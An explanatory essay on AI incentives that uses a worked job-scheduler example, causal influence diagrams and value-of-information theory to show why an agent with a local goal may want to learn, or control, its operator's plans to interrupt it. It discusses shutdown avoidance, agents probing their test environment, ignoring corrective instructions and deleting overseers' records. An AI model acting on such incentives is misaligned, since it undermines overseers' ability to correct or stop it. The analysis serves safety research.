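# Why agents with local goals want information about the outside world, and whether that leads to control

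## What does an agent with a local goal gain from knowing about the world outside?

In decision theory, and in artificial intelligence research that draws on it, an agent is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve an objective. A utility function expresses the objective by assigning a number to each possible outcome. Agents seldom know which outcome an action will produce, so the standard theory has them multiply each outcome's number by its probability given the action and add up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and an expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility. Saying that such an agent "cares about" something means only that its utility varies with that thing, not that it has feelings.

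An agent has a local goal when its utility depends only on what happens inside some bounded domain, such as a task, a sealed room, a simulation, or one night's work on one machine. An outside variable is any fact or process beyond that boundary, such as the weather, the price of electricity, or the intentions of the people who run the machine. Those people are usually also overseers, which are people or systems that can inspect, score, correct, interrupt or shut down the agent.

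The utility of a local goal depends directly only on what happens inside its domain. If a program that sorts files does the same work on two nights, both nights have the same utility, whatever else happened in the world. But events outside the domain can affect what happens inside it. For example, a power cut in the next town can stop the program from sorting files, even though its utility function doesn't include power cuts.

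The essay *Locality of goals* roughly measures how local a goal is by how far from the system one must look to check whether it has been achieved. "My sensor reads 23" is about as local as a goal can be, "keep this room at 23 degrees" is somewhat less local, and "no deaths from cancer anywhere" is hardly local at all. Distance in time also counts, so a robot that aims to twitch as much as possible in the next second has a more local goal than one that aims to twitch for as long as it can. A reader objected in a comment that the goal alone does not fix the distance, since someone might move the room to the other side of the continent. This objection is much weaker if locality is defined by what utility depends on, because the goal still depends only on that room, wherever it is. More importantly, locality in the essay's sense describes what a system cares about, not how much of the world it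 models. A thermostat and a supercomputer with a model of the whole atmosphere could both have the goal of keeping one room at 23 degrees.

### Why people hope for local goals

Interest in local goals comes largely from a worry about goals that aren't local. Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro put forward the thesis of instrumental convergence, which Gallow sets out in *Instrumental Divergence*. It holds that whatever an intelligent agent ultimately wants, it will probably have reason to survive, to keep its desires as they are, to improve itself and to acquire resources, since all of these help with almost any goal. Some accounts add power to the list, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) places that idea at the centre of recent fears of an AI catastrophe. As a special case, an AI with nearly any goal has a reason to make its own shutdown less likely, because "you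 can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* puts it. An AI that would reliably cooperate with correction instead is usually called "corrigible".

Local goals seem to give an agent little reason to seek power. Gallow, who doubts much of the convergence thesis, imagines a superintelligence whose only desire is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would only delay the milk, so it would be irrational. Carlsmith, in an essay on the conditions under which an AI would seek power, argues that the agent must care about consequences far enough ahead to acquire the power and then use it. Someone with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from breaking into other people's computers for extra processing power, but might not have the time.

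*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a formal design for an agent with a local goal. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and chooses actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room. Until then the agent cannot affect the outside world, and by then it has received all its reward for the episode. Changing the outside world therefore does not increase that reward, so the agent should be indifferent to gaining power there.

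A goal with a limited quantity still needs a time limit. In a well-known example from Bostrom, an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips can always become slightly more certain of success by counting them again, so it may keep using resources on the count forever. A deadline prevents this, but the agent still has some stake in what its overseers do before then. If it cares only about tonight's work, it has good reason to avoid being shut down at nine this evening, though not tomorrow.

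These arguments concern what the agent would want to bring about in the outside world. What it would want to know about that world is a separate question, which a numerical example makes easier to work through.

### The scheduler

Suppose a scheduler decides which jobs to run on one computer cluster, and its score counts only the work finished there tonight. It can start a long job, which earns 10 points if it finishes and 0 if the operator shuts down the cluster before morning, or run a series of short jobs, which earn 6 points either way. The operator has already decided whether to shut down the cluster tonight and will not change that decision. The scheduler has no information about the decision and assigns each possibility a 50% chance.

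An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem like this one. Decision analysts developed such diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned the tool round and used it to predict what a machine-learning system would do if it had learned to pursue its objective as well as possible. A diagram has decision nodes for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it is trying to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else. The scheduler's diagram has five nodes, joined like this:

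- P → X → U
- P → C
- D → U

P is the operator's plan, X is whether an interruption occurs, and U is the amount of work finished, which is the scheduler's utility. C is an entry in the operator's calendar, and D is the choice of job. Each arrow stands for a causal effect, which makes the diagram a causal influence diagram. The plan determines whether an interruption occurs, and the interruption affects how much work gets done. The plan also leads the operator to write something in the calendar. The choice of job affects the work, but no path leads from D to P, so in this first version of the example nothing the scheduler does tonight can affect the operator's plan.

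The diagram shows the boundary of the domain. Only X and D have arrows into U, so the plan affects the score only through the interruption. The scheduler's problem would be the same if the operator were replaced by a thunderstorm that knocks out the power on half of all nights.

Arrows into a decision node are information links, which show what the agent observes before it chooses. In the diagram above, no arrow enters D, so the scheduler observes nothing first and its policy is a single choice of job. If we add the arrow C → D, the scheduler can read the calendar before choosing. A policy is then a rule that covers each possible reading, such as "long job if the evening is blank, short jobs if it shows maintenance". The optimal policy is the rule with the highest expected utility. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives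 a similar example, in which a system recommends how many calories a person should eat. Ideally it would know how active the person is, but it cannot measure that, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. The calendar is a proxy for the plan in roughly the way the step count is a proxy for exercise.

### What the operator's plan is worth

How much would it help the scheduler to know the plan? Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, defined the relevant quantity in 1966 and called it the value of information. One takes the decision problem twice, once with an information link from the variable to the decision and once without, finds the best expected utility the agent can reach in each version, and subtracts:

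value of information for P = (best expected utility with P → D) − (best expected utility without it)

The comparison is meaningful only if the agent can choose a new policy in each version. The decision must also not affect the variable, since an agent cannot observe the result of a choice before making it. When the difference is positive, the agent has an information incentive for the variable, which older papers call an observation incentive.

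Without information about the plan, the long job has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and the short jobs have 6, so the scheduler runs the short jobs. If it knows the plan, it runs the long job on the quiet nights and the short jobs on the others, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Knowing the plan therefore raises its expected utility by 2 points.

All of that gain comes from nights when the knowledge changes the scheduler's choice. On half of all nights, it learns that no interruption is coming, switches to the long job and earns 10 points instead of 6. On the other half, it learns that the operator will interrupt and runs the short jobs, as it would have done without knowing. Gaining 4 points on half the nights gives an average gain of 2 points a night.

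An agent rarely knows someone else's plans perfectly. Suppose the scheduler sees only a forecast, perhaps from the operator's carelessly kept calendar, and the forecast is right 80% of the time whichever plan the operator has made. When it predicts a quiet night, the long job has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, which beats the 6 from the short jobs. When it predicts an interruption, the long job's expected utility falls to 2, so the scheduler runs the short jobs. Each prediction comes up half the time, so the scheduler can expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7, which is 1 point more than it could expect without the forecast.

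| Accuracy of the forecast | Best expected score | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 0 |
| 60% | 6 | 0 |
| 70% | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 7 | 1 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 8 | 2 |

A forecast that is 60% accurate still gives some information about the operator's plan, since it predicts the plan better than chance, but it has no value to the scheduler. After a prediction of a quiet night, the long job has an expected utility of exactly 6, no better than the short jobs, and with any less accuracy it does worse. (A forecast that is wrong often enough becomes useful again, because the scheduler can assume the opposite of what it predicts, so 20% accuracy is as good as 80%.) Information about an outside variable has value for a given goal only if it could lead the agent to a better choice.

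The value of information also depends on how uncertain the agent already is. If the operator interrupts only one night in ten, the scheduler runs the long job without checking the operator's plan and expects 9. If it knew the plan for certain, it would expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, a gain of 0.6.

These figures are upper limits on what the scheduler would give up for information. In the original problem, it would give up anything short of 2 points' worth of computing time to learn the plan, and anything short of 1 point's worth for the 80% forecast. This doesn't imply that it will go looking. Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with their aims, yet most people sensibly don't try to get it, because trying would demand too much and probably fail. Similarly, if the scheduler had to give up 3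 points to find out the plan, it would do better to stay ignorant.

### Why free information never hurts a lone agent

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a general result for cases where gathering evidence uses none of the agent's resources. In these cases, fuller evidence leads to better bets, or at least to none that are worse in expectation. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts the puzzle behind this result. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why a person betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on all the available evidence to one based on part of it, given that each is correct relative to its own evidence.

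Write f(j, k) for the probability of making observation k, multiplied by the expected utility of action j once the agent has made that observation. Good's theorem then rests on one line:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

On the left, the agent observes first and picks the best action for each observation, while on the right it picks one action for all of them. The left side is at least as large as the right because an agent that has looked can still do what it would have done without looking. For the scheduler with perfect knowledge, the long job contributes 5 on the quiet nights and 0 on the others, and the short jobs contribute 3 on each kind of night. Picking the best job for each kind of night gives 5 + 3 = 8, while picking one job for every night gives at most 6. The two sides are equal only when one action is best whatever the agent observes, as with the 60% forecast.

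Others had reached much the same result earlier. Frank Ramsey proved a version in a note he left unpublished, and Leonard Savage proved another in 1954. Torsell adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, whose 1931 paper includes a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, where the photographs will come out only if the weather is fine. The photographer has good reason to check a forecast, even though the weather matters for this decision only because it affects the photographs.

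That example fits local goals closely, and so does the theorem, because its proof doesn't restrict what the utility is about. The utility may be the welfare of humanity or the number of jobs finished on one cluster by morning, and the states the agent is uncertain about may lie anywhere. Fewer facts usually bear on a narrower goal (a graphical test can identify which ones), but any that do are still worth having for the reason the theorem gives.

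The theorem requires that the observation is free, that the agent updates its probabilities by the standard rule (Bayesian conditioning), and that looking does not alter the facts that decide how well each action turns out. The last condition can fail when other agents are involved. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that an adversary who knows an agent has gained information may behave more cautiously, which can leave that agent worse off. In the earlier example, the operator interrupts one night in ten, and the scheduler expects 9 without looking. If the operator learns that the scheduler can now read the plan, and responds by interrupting on half of all nights, the informed scheduler can expect only 8.

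Real agents do pick up facts about the people running them. In early runs of the experiments in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), which placed AI agents in a small simulated world, some agents read the source code that defined the world, and some found parallel runs by accident and began to interact with them. Others inferred from the surrounding folders that they were subjects of an experiment and started writing notes about what it was testing. The experimenters then gave each agent its own restricted view of the file system and cut off all network access except to the simulated world. In the diagram's terms, they removed information links. The agents' behavior is weak evidence of an information incentive, since an agent that works with files may routinely open whatever is nearby, whether or not the contents help with its task. Removing a link does not change the value of information,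 which is defined as what the agent would gain if the link were there.

The scheduler has an information incentive by construction. It would give up as much as 2 points of utility to know what the operator intends to do tonight, even though the operator could retire or fall ill tomorrow without changing the scheduler's utility. This interest may be no more sinister than a farmer's interest in the forecast, since reading a plan doesn't change it. But the scheduler would be learning when an overseer will step in, and Carlsmith's preconditions for an AI to seek power include a model of the world good enough for it to recognise opportunities to do so.

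## Which outside variables does a local goal make worth knowing?

Calculating the value of the operator's plan required a probability for every event and a score for every outcome. Designers seldom have these numbers for a real system. They are more likely to know which things can affect which others, and that is often enough to show that a variable is not worth knowing. The way to show this relies on d-separation, a rule Verma and Pearl published in 1988 for determining, using only a diagram of these effects, whether one variable can carry information about another.

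### How information travels through a diagram

Two variables are independent, given what an agent has observed, if learning the value of one would not change the probabilities the agent should assign to the other. To find out whether they must be independent, one looks at the paths between them. A path can follow the arrows or run against them, and at each variable along the way the arrows form one of three patterns:

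- a chain, A → B → C
- a fork, A ← B → C
- a collider, A → B ← C

In the scheduler's diagram, P → X → U is a chain. The plan helps predict how much work will get done because it leads to the interruption. But an agent that already knows whether there will be an interruption learns nothing more about the work from the plan, because observing the middle variable of a chain closes it.

The calendar (C) and the interruption (X) form a fork, C ← P → X. Neither causes the other, but both come from the operator's plan (P), so each is evidence of the other. Observing the middle variable closes a fork too, so someone who knows the plan learns nothing more about the interruption from the calendar.

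A collider works the other way round: it stays closed until someone observes the middle variable or one of its effects. In an example of Pearl's, either a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, so news of an earthquake is normally no evidence about burglars. Once the alarm is ringing, the same news makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake explains the noise. A call from the security company also opens the collider, because the call is an effect of the alarm.

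A path is open if it is open at every variable along it. If every path between two variables is closed, the observations d-separate them, and they are independent given those observations, whatever probabilities the model contains.

### The criterion

For problems with a single decision D, Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 exactly when a diagram allows a variable V to have a positive value of information. V must not be downstream of D, and there must be an open path between V and some utility that D affects, given D itself and everything else the agent observes before choosing. In symbols, with O for the agent's observations and U_D for the utilities downstream of D, the condition is

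V ⊥̸ U_D | {D} ∪ (O \ {V})

where ⊥̸ stands for "has an open path to". The restriction to utilities that D affects matters because some information improves predictions without improving choices. Suppose the scheduler also received points for the output of a neighbouring cluster that it had no way to influence. News about that cluster would help the scheduler predict its score but would do nothing to raise it.

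An earlier paper by Everitt and colleagues (2019) explains how to run the test by hand. The method is to mark the decision and every observed variable except V, then follow the arrows forward from the decision to a utility, and from there trace back against the arrows. A backward route can turn forward again at any unmarked variable, but it stops at a marked one. A forward route that reaches a marked variable turns back along one of the other arrows leading into it. V passes if one of these routes reaches it.

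When the scheduler observes nothing, only D has a mark. D leads forward to U. Two arrows enter U, one from D and one from X. The route back from U stops at D, but through X it continues back to P and can then go forward to C. The interruption (X), the plan (P) and the calendar (C) therefore all pass. The plan is worth 2 points, as before, and a calendar that is right 80% of the time is worth 1. The calendar passes although it causes nothing in the scheduler's domain. Tearing it up before the scheduler could read it would not change which nights are quiet.

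Colliders can make even more remote facts worth knowing. Suppose the calendar is sometimes wrong because the operator is sometimes careless. On 60% of nights the operator fills it in properly, and it matches the plan exactly. On the other 40% the entry is random and so right half the time, which gives the same 80% accuracy overall. Let K be whether the operator took care today, which adds the arrow K → C to the diagram. K has no effect on tonight's work, and by itself it doesn't help the scheduler predict that work, because the path K → C ← P → X → U is closed at C. But if the scheduler can read the calendar, the path opens. On careful nights the scheduler can rely on the calendar and expect 8, and on careless nights it can ignore the calendar, run the short jobs and earn 6. The average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2, compared with 7 from the calendar alone, so knowing K adds 0.2 points.

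### Screening off

Now suppose the operator announces, before the scheduler chooses, whether there will be an interruption tonight. This adds the link X → D and puts a mark on X. Both routes back from U now stop, one at D and the other at X, so the plan, the calendar and the operator's habits all fail the test. The announcement screens them off, because the scheduler expects 8 points with the announcement and still expects 8 if it also learns everything else about the operator. In the fitness-tracker example from the 2019 paper, the step count likewise screens off an estimate of walking distance. The estimate comes entirely from the step count, so a system that has the count can ignore the estimate.

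A rough warning is not enough to screen off the plan. If the announcement were right only 90% of the time, the scheduler would expect a score of 7.5 using the announcement and 8 using the plan, so learning the plan would still be worth 0.5. The announcement must also cover every route by which the plan affects the score. If the operator might reduce the cluster's power instead of shutting it down, and low power slows the long job, then even an exact announcement about interruptions would not screen off the plan, because the plan would also affect the score by a path that does not go through X.

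An agent can therefore gain from knowing about variables outside the domain its utility depends on, however distant they are and whatever date they concern. A maintenance schedule for next month covers work that the scheduler will never get credit for, but if the operator drew it up together with tonight's plan, it is evidence about tonight. A variable outside the domain is worthless in every model only if it has no open path to a utility the agent can affect, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Some variables have no path to such a utility, and others have only closed paths. For example, the exact announcement closes the path from the plan, and an unread calendar closes the path from the operator's care.

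Screening off the overseers in this way has a drawback, because an agent has less reason to listen to people whose messages are worth nothing to it. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, note that if a human overseer's corrective instruction can reach an agent's decision only through observations with no value, some optimal policy ignores the instruction. If the announcement is exact, the scheduler can earn its maximum score while disregarding everything else the operator writes, including a request to leave half the cluster free.

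### Possible and actual incentives

An observation that passes the test is called "requisite". An agent can drop all its nonrequisite observations without loss, since some optimal policy doesn't use them. In one of the 2021 paper's examples, a university predicts the grades of new students. Under the diagram's assumptions, the quality of a student's high school affects later grades but gender does not, so the high school is a requisite observation and gender is not.

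If a variable fails the test, it has no value in any model that fits the diagram. If it passes, the diagram "admits" an information incentive, which means that the variable has value in at least one such model. Whether it has value in a particular model depends on that model's probabilities and scores.

Suppose the scheduler has both the 90% accurate warning and the 80% accurate calendar, and their errors are independent. The path C ← P → X → U is open, because the warning is sometimes wrong and so leaves X uncertain. But if the warning indicates a quiet night and the calendar indicates an interruption, the probability of a quiet night is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. The long job then has an expected utility of 6.9, so the scheduler should still run it. If they disagree the other way round, the probability of a quiet night is about 31% and the short jobs are better. The calendar is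 therefore worth nothing to the scheduler, because it does best to follow the warning every time.

| Observed before the choice | Variable tested | Open path to the score? | Value in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Plan | Yes | 2 |
| Nothing | Calendar | Yes | 1 |
| Nothing | Operator's care | No | 0 |
| Calendar | Plan | Yes | 1 |
| Calendar | Operator's care | Yes | 0.2 |
| 90% accurate warning | Plan | Yes | 0.5 |
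| 90% accurate warning | Calendar | Yes | 0 |
| Exact announcement | Plan, calendar or operator's care | No | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the test can overestimate incentives. They suggested that such cases might be exceptional, because Meek had proved in 1995 that variables with an open path between them are dependent under almost all probabilities. The scheduler counts against this suggestion, because a calendar is worthless to it over a wide range of accuracies, from 40% to 60%. The calendar still depends on the plan at every accuracy except exactly 50%.

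The same gap between dependence and value delayed the proof of the criterion. Fagiuoli and Zaffalon in 1998, and Lauritzen and Nilsson in 2001, proved that observations without an open path are worthless. Much of this early work aimed to speed up computation, since an agent with fewer observations has fewer policies to search through. Nielsen and Jensen tried in 1999 to prove the converse, that an open path makes value possible. According to Everitt and colleagues, Nielsen and Jensen showed only that the utility depends on the variable, and they misstated the condition by treating the variable under test as already known.

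For any diagram with an open path, the 2021 proof constructs a model in which the variable has value. In the simplest case, the agent scores 1 for matching a hidden coin flip and 0 otherwise, and the variable is a copy of the coin, so observing it raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1. Where the path contains a collider, the model works like a cipher. The scheduler would face something similar if the operator flipped a coin each evening and, on heads, wrote the opposite of the plan in the calendar. Neither the calendar nor the result of the flip would then be worth anything alone, but together they would reveal the plan and be worth 2 points. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, and separately Lee and Bareinboim, independently found the same result in 2020, after a preprint of the proof had appeared.

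### Variables the agent cannot observe

If the agent already observes a variable, an information incentive means that its best choice may depend on what it sees. The test also applies to variables the agent can't observe, and Everitt and colleagues offer two interpretations of that case. The agent may infer the variable from things it can observe, as the scheduler infers the plan from the calendar. Or the agent may find a way to observe it that the diagram left out. For example, a company might order another market analysis before it decides, or a poker player might sneak a look at an opponent's cards. A diagram of poker has no arrow from the opponent's cards to the player's bet because the rules forbid looking, so the value of adding that arrow is what the player would gain by cheating.

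Inference from proxies is hard to detect from outside, since two agents can use the same observation for different purposes. The 2019 paper illustrates this with the case of Berkeley, which admitted men at a higher rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. Imagine two universities that use the same information about each applicant, including choice of department, and differ only in their objectives. One only wants the right number of students in each department, and it has no information incentive for gender. The other secretly wants to change the balance of men and women, so it may be using department as a proxy for gender. Similarly, an operator who sees the scheduler open the calendar cannot tell from this alone whether it is checking which jobs are due or looking for signs of an interruption.

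### Several decisions

Most agents make more than one decision, and a later decision can change what is worth knowing at an earlier one. Suppose the scheduler reads the calendar at eight and writes itself a note, then reads the note at midnight and picks a job. If the operator makes an exact announcement just before midnight, the note is useless, and so was reading the calendar at eight. If one applies the single-decision test only to the choice at eight, the calendar wrongly appears useful, because there is an open path from it to the score.

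The remedy is to remove a link that fails the test, test the remaining links in the smaller diagram, and repeat until none fails. In this example, the first link to remove is the one from the note to the midnight choice. Nothing the scheduler does at eight then leads to the score, so the link from the calendar also fails and is removed. Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this procedure in 2000 and proved that it removes only worthless links. They also showed that the order of removal does not affect the result.

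van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved the converse for a large class of diagrams: every link from a chance variable that survives has a positive value in some model. The hard part was that a later decision can make up for ignorance at an earlier one. If the agent will see the coin at midnight, it can match the coin then, and it gains nothing by looking at eight. The proof therefore builds models in which the later decision earns an extra reward only by passing on what the earlier one chose.

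The result holds for "soluble" diagrams, meaning the agent can find the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed at earlier ones. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done always meets this condition, and some forgetful agents do too. The scheduler with the midnight announcement meets it because it can ignore the note. Without the announcement, the scheduler fails the condition, because a tick in the note could mean "quiet night" or "interruption" depending on the rule for writing notes at eight, and it can't choose the best response without knowing that rule. The result also excludes links that remind an agent of its own past decisions. Such a link can remain after the procedure and still be worthless in every model, since an agent that settles a choice in advance needs no record of it.

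Van Merwijk and colleagues considered an application in which a human suggests an action at each step and an AI system decides what to do. Each suggestion can have positive value for the system because it carries information about the reward, even if the system places no value on obedience.

For diagrams that are not soluble, Lee and Bareinboim published a more powerful criterion in 2020, but it isn't known whether it identifies every worthless observation. Carey and colleagues proved that one of its conditions is necessary for a wide class of diagrams, but had difficulty with the others. To show that an observation can matter, they need a model in which the agent does worse without it, but the agent can sometimes pass itself the missing information through its own decisions. In one of their examples, the agent encodes a hidden bit in two other decisions and recovers it by comparing them,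 so it doesn't need to observe the bit directly. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives a sufficient condition for dropping observations when a policy involves several decisions, but not a complete criterion. The unsettled cases include ordinary ones, such as an agent that works in shifts and leaves notes for itself.

### Limits of the test

The criterion doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. Once the scheduler can read the calendar, learning the plan adds 1 point to its expected score and learning the operator's care adds only 0.2, but both pass. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by studying the largest factor by which extra information could multiply an agent's expected payoff, given only the structure of its choices and observations and allowing any non-negative payoffs. Perfect knowledge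 of the plan raises the scheduler's expected score from 6 to 8, a factor of 1.33. With two possible plans and two kinds of job, the factor can't exceed 2. It would reach 2 if each kind of job earned 10 points on one kind of night and nothing on the other, because the scheduler would then expect 5 points without the plan and 10 with it. With ten possible plans that each call for a different job, the factor could reach 10.

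A low ceiling of this kind would limit what an agent could gain from a piece of information, even if nobody knew the agent's goal. But ceilings are hard to compute in large problems. Berker and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for perfect information, so no method is fast in every case unless P = NP. The problem becomes manageable when each group of situations that the agent cannot tell apart is small.

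The test also requires a correct diagram. Everitt and colleagues observe that designers often know the causal relationships, because many of them follow from how they built the agent and its objective. This gives more assurance about variables inside the domain than about those outside it. The scheduler's designers know how they calculate its score, but they may not know every effect of the operator's plans. Suppose the operator always turns down the cooling an hour before an interruption, and the scheduler can read the room temperature. If the designers leave out the arrow from the plan to the temperature, the thermometer will be classed as useless, even though it may be a better guide to interruptions than the calendar.

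An unnecessary arrow between two outside variables can only create open paths, so at worst it makes the test report an incentive that isn't there. But a missing arrow can make the test miss a real incentive, so a finding that an outside variable is worthless is only as reliable as the designers' reasons for leaving arrows out.

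## How does an incentive to know differ from an incentive to control?

Knowing the operator's plan is worth 2 points to the scheduler, but deciding the plan would be worth 4. If the scheduler could make every night quiet, it would always run the long job and score 10, instead of the 6 it expects now.

Decision analysts call this larger figure the value of control. Shachter and Heckerman (2016), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, describe it as the most a decision maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control an uncertain variable in the best possible way:

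value of control for V = (best expected utility if the agent also sets how V behaves) − (best expected utility if it does not)

The wizard can fix V at one value or give it a new rule that sets V based on the variables that already have arrows into it. For example, the wizard could cancel every interruption or make the calendar match the plan exactly. The definition also assumes that the wizard's intervention has no side effects. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate such side effects with the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for wealth and gets it through his son's death. If the scheduler could prevent interruptions only by damaging the cluster, it would gain less than 4 points.

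### What the agent can actually do

The value of control can be positive even when the agent has no way to exercise control. A chess program, for example, would always gain if its opponent resigned immediately, even if it had no way to make that happen (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*). The value of information can likewise be positive when the agent has no way to get the information. A pilot would gain from knowing the plane's altitude even if the altimeter were broken beyond repair. Carey and colleagues therefore defined two further incentives that take account of what the agent can influence and observe.

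One is the instrumental control incentive, which is defined by splitting the agent's decision into two copies, one that affects the world only through a variable V and one that affects it in every other way. V has an instrumental control incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing the first copy could change the expected utility.

The other is the response incentive. V has one if, under every optimal policy, changing V after the policy is fixed would sometimes change the agent's decision. Designers usually want an off switch to have a response incentive, since they want the agent to stop when someone presses it.

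In an example from the same paper, a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test decides whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects attendance, which affects the results, so attendance can have an instrumental control incentive. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class, which also affects attendance, so this number can have a response incentive. Illness affects attendance too, but the lecturer can neither foresee nor prevent it. Knowing who will be ill would be useful, and keeping everyone healthy would be more useful, but illness has neither of the two narrower incentives, response or instrumental control.

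### Why the tests differ

Information can travel in both directions along a causal arrow, but influence travels only forward. As Everitt and colleagues explain in a later essay, rain and wet ground are evidence of each other, but pouring water on the ground does not make it rain. The test for value of information therefore checks for open paths, which can run against the arrows, while the tests for the other three incentives check only for directed paths, which follow the arrows all the way.

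To test for value of control or a response incentive, one first removes the information links from observations that fail the test for value of information. The essay's example is Mr Jones, who decides each morning whether to water the lawn. The newspaper arrives before he decides, so a directed path could run from the newspaper through the sprinkler to the grass. But its arrival is unrelated to the weather, so an optimal policy can ignore it, and controlling the newspaper would not help the grass.

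The table applies all four tests to the scheduler. The numbers are points, calculated for a calendar that is right 80% of the time.

| Incentive | What it means | Test on the diagram | Calendar unread | Calendar read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Observing V before deciding would raise the best expected utility | D does not lead to V, and V has an open path to a utility that D affects, given D and the other observations | Plan 2, interruption 2, calendar 1 | Plan 1, interruption 1, calendar 1 |
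| Value of control | Setting how V behaves would raise the best expected utility | A directed path runs from V to a utility, after the removal of useless information links | Plan 4, interruption 4, score 4 | Plan 3, interruption 3, calendar 1, score 3 |
| Instrumental control incentive | Under every optimal policy, the decision's effect through V matters to expected utility | A directed path runs from D through V to a utility, or ends at V if V is itself a utility | Score | Score |
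| Response incentive | Every optimal policy sometimes changes its decision when someone changes V | A directed path runs from V to D, after the removal of useless information links | None | Plan, calendar |

Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that the tests for control and response incentives are exact in the same sense as the test for information incentives. A variable has the incentive in at least one model if it passes the test and in none if it fails.

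Once the scheduler reads the calendar, the plan can affect its choice of job, so the plan has a response incentive. The interruption does not, because no arrow leads from it to the calendar or the decision. The calendar also becomes worth controlling, since making it perfectly accurate would raise the expected score from 7 to 8. This is control for information, in which the agent gains by making an observation more informative. Forcing the calendar to stay blank every night would lower the expected score by 1 point, because the scheduler could no longer use it to predict the plan.

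In both versions, the score is the only variable with an instrumental control incentive. The scheduler would gain more from controlling the operator's plan than from anything it could learn, but none of its actions can affect the plan. That conclusion depends on the diagram being complete. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues illustrates the risk of an incomplete diagram with Super Mario World, a video game in which the right sequence of moves makes the machine run arbitrary code. A program playing the game might in principle use such moves to change its own reward, and an ordinary diagram of the game would leave out that possibility.

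The direction of the arrows also matters. Suppose a designer draws the arrow between the plan and the calendar the wrong way round, as C → P, and adjusts the probabilities to fit. The plan and the calendar still agree on 80% of nights, so every value of information stays the same. But a directed path now runs from the calendar through the plan to the score, and a blank entry appears to make a quiet night 80% likely. On this diagram, controlling the calendar would be worth 2 points, but it is actually worth nothing to a scheduler that doesn't read it. An agent that made the same mistake would have a reason to delete the operator's entries. Everitt and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that their result on value of information does not need causal arrows, but their results on control and response do.

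### Where knowing and controlling come apart

Many variables are worth both knowing and controlling, or neither. The 2019 paper's fitness-tracker example, in which a system recommends how much a person should eat, includes two exceptions.

Exercise leaves people with dirty gym clothes. Seeing the clothes would help the system estimate how much someone had exercised, especially if that person takes off the tracker at the gym. But dirtying the clothes in some other way would not make anyone fitter. Exercise causes both the fitness and the dirty clothes, so there is an open path from the clothes to fitness but no directed path.

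The opposite is true of the tracker's designer, whose skill is worth improving but not worth observing. The designer's skill affects the firmware, which affects the step count the system relies on. If the system already knows exactly how the firmware works, learning about the designer adds nothing. But a better designer would have made a better tracker, which would have led to better recommendations.

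For the scheduler, an unread calendar is like the gym clothes, because reading it is worth 1 point and altering it is worth nothing. The counterpart to the designer is a manager who trained the operator to keep the calendar and affects tonight's work in no other way. Suppose the scheduler reads the calendar and also knows whether the operator filled it in carefully, which gives an expected score of 7.2. Learning about the manager would not help the scheduler. But a manager whose training made the operator careful every night would raise the expected score to 8, so controlling the manager could be worth 0.8.

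When a variable is screened off, an agent has no reason to learn about it but may still have a reason to control it. For example, after an exact announcement about interruptions, the scheduler gains nothing by learning the operator's plan, but it would still gain 2 points if it could cancel the interruptions.

The plan keeps its response incentive in this case, because it affects the announcement and the scheduler acts on the announcement. In the 2021 paper's example of a university that predicts students' grades, race affects which high school a student attends, and the university observes the high school. Under the diagram's assumptions, also learning the student's race would not improve the prediction. Every optimal policy may still respond to race, because the student might have attended a different school if their race had been different. Checking only what the university would like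 to know would miss this response.

### Why control is often worth more

The plan is worth 4 points to control and 2 to know, and a short argument shows why control comes out ahead. Let V be an outside variable, and let h(v) be the best expected utility the agent can reach once it learns that V has the value v. Before it looks, an agent that is about to observe V expects the average of these figures, weighted by the probability p(v) of each value. An agent that controls V can choose the value with the highest figure. A maximum is never less than an average, so

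maxᵥ h(v) ≥ Σᵥ p(v) h(v)

Subtracting what the agent could expect with neither advantage from both sides leaves the value of control on the left and the value of information on the right. For the scheduler, h is 10 on a quiet night and 6 on a night with an interruption. The maximum is 10 and the average is 8. With neither advantage the scheduler could expect 6, so control is worth 4 and information is worth 2.

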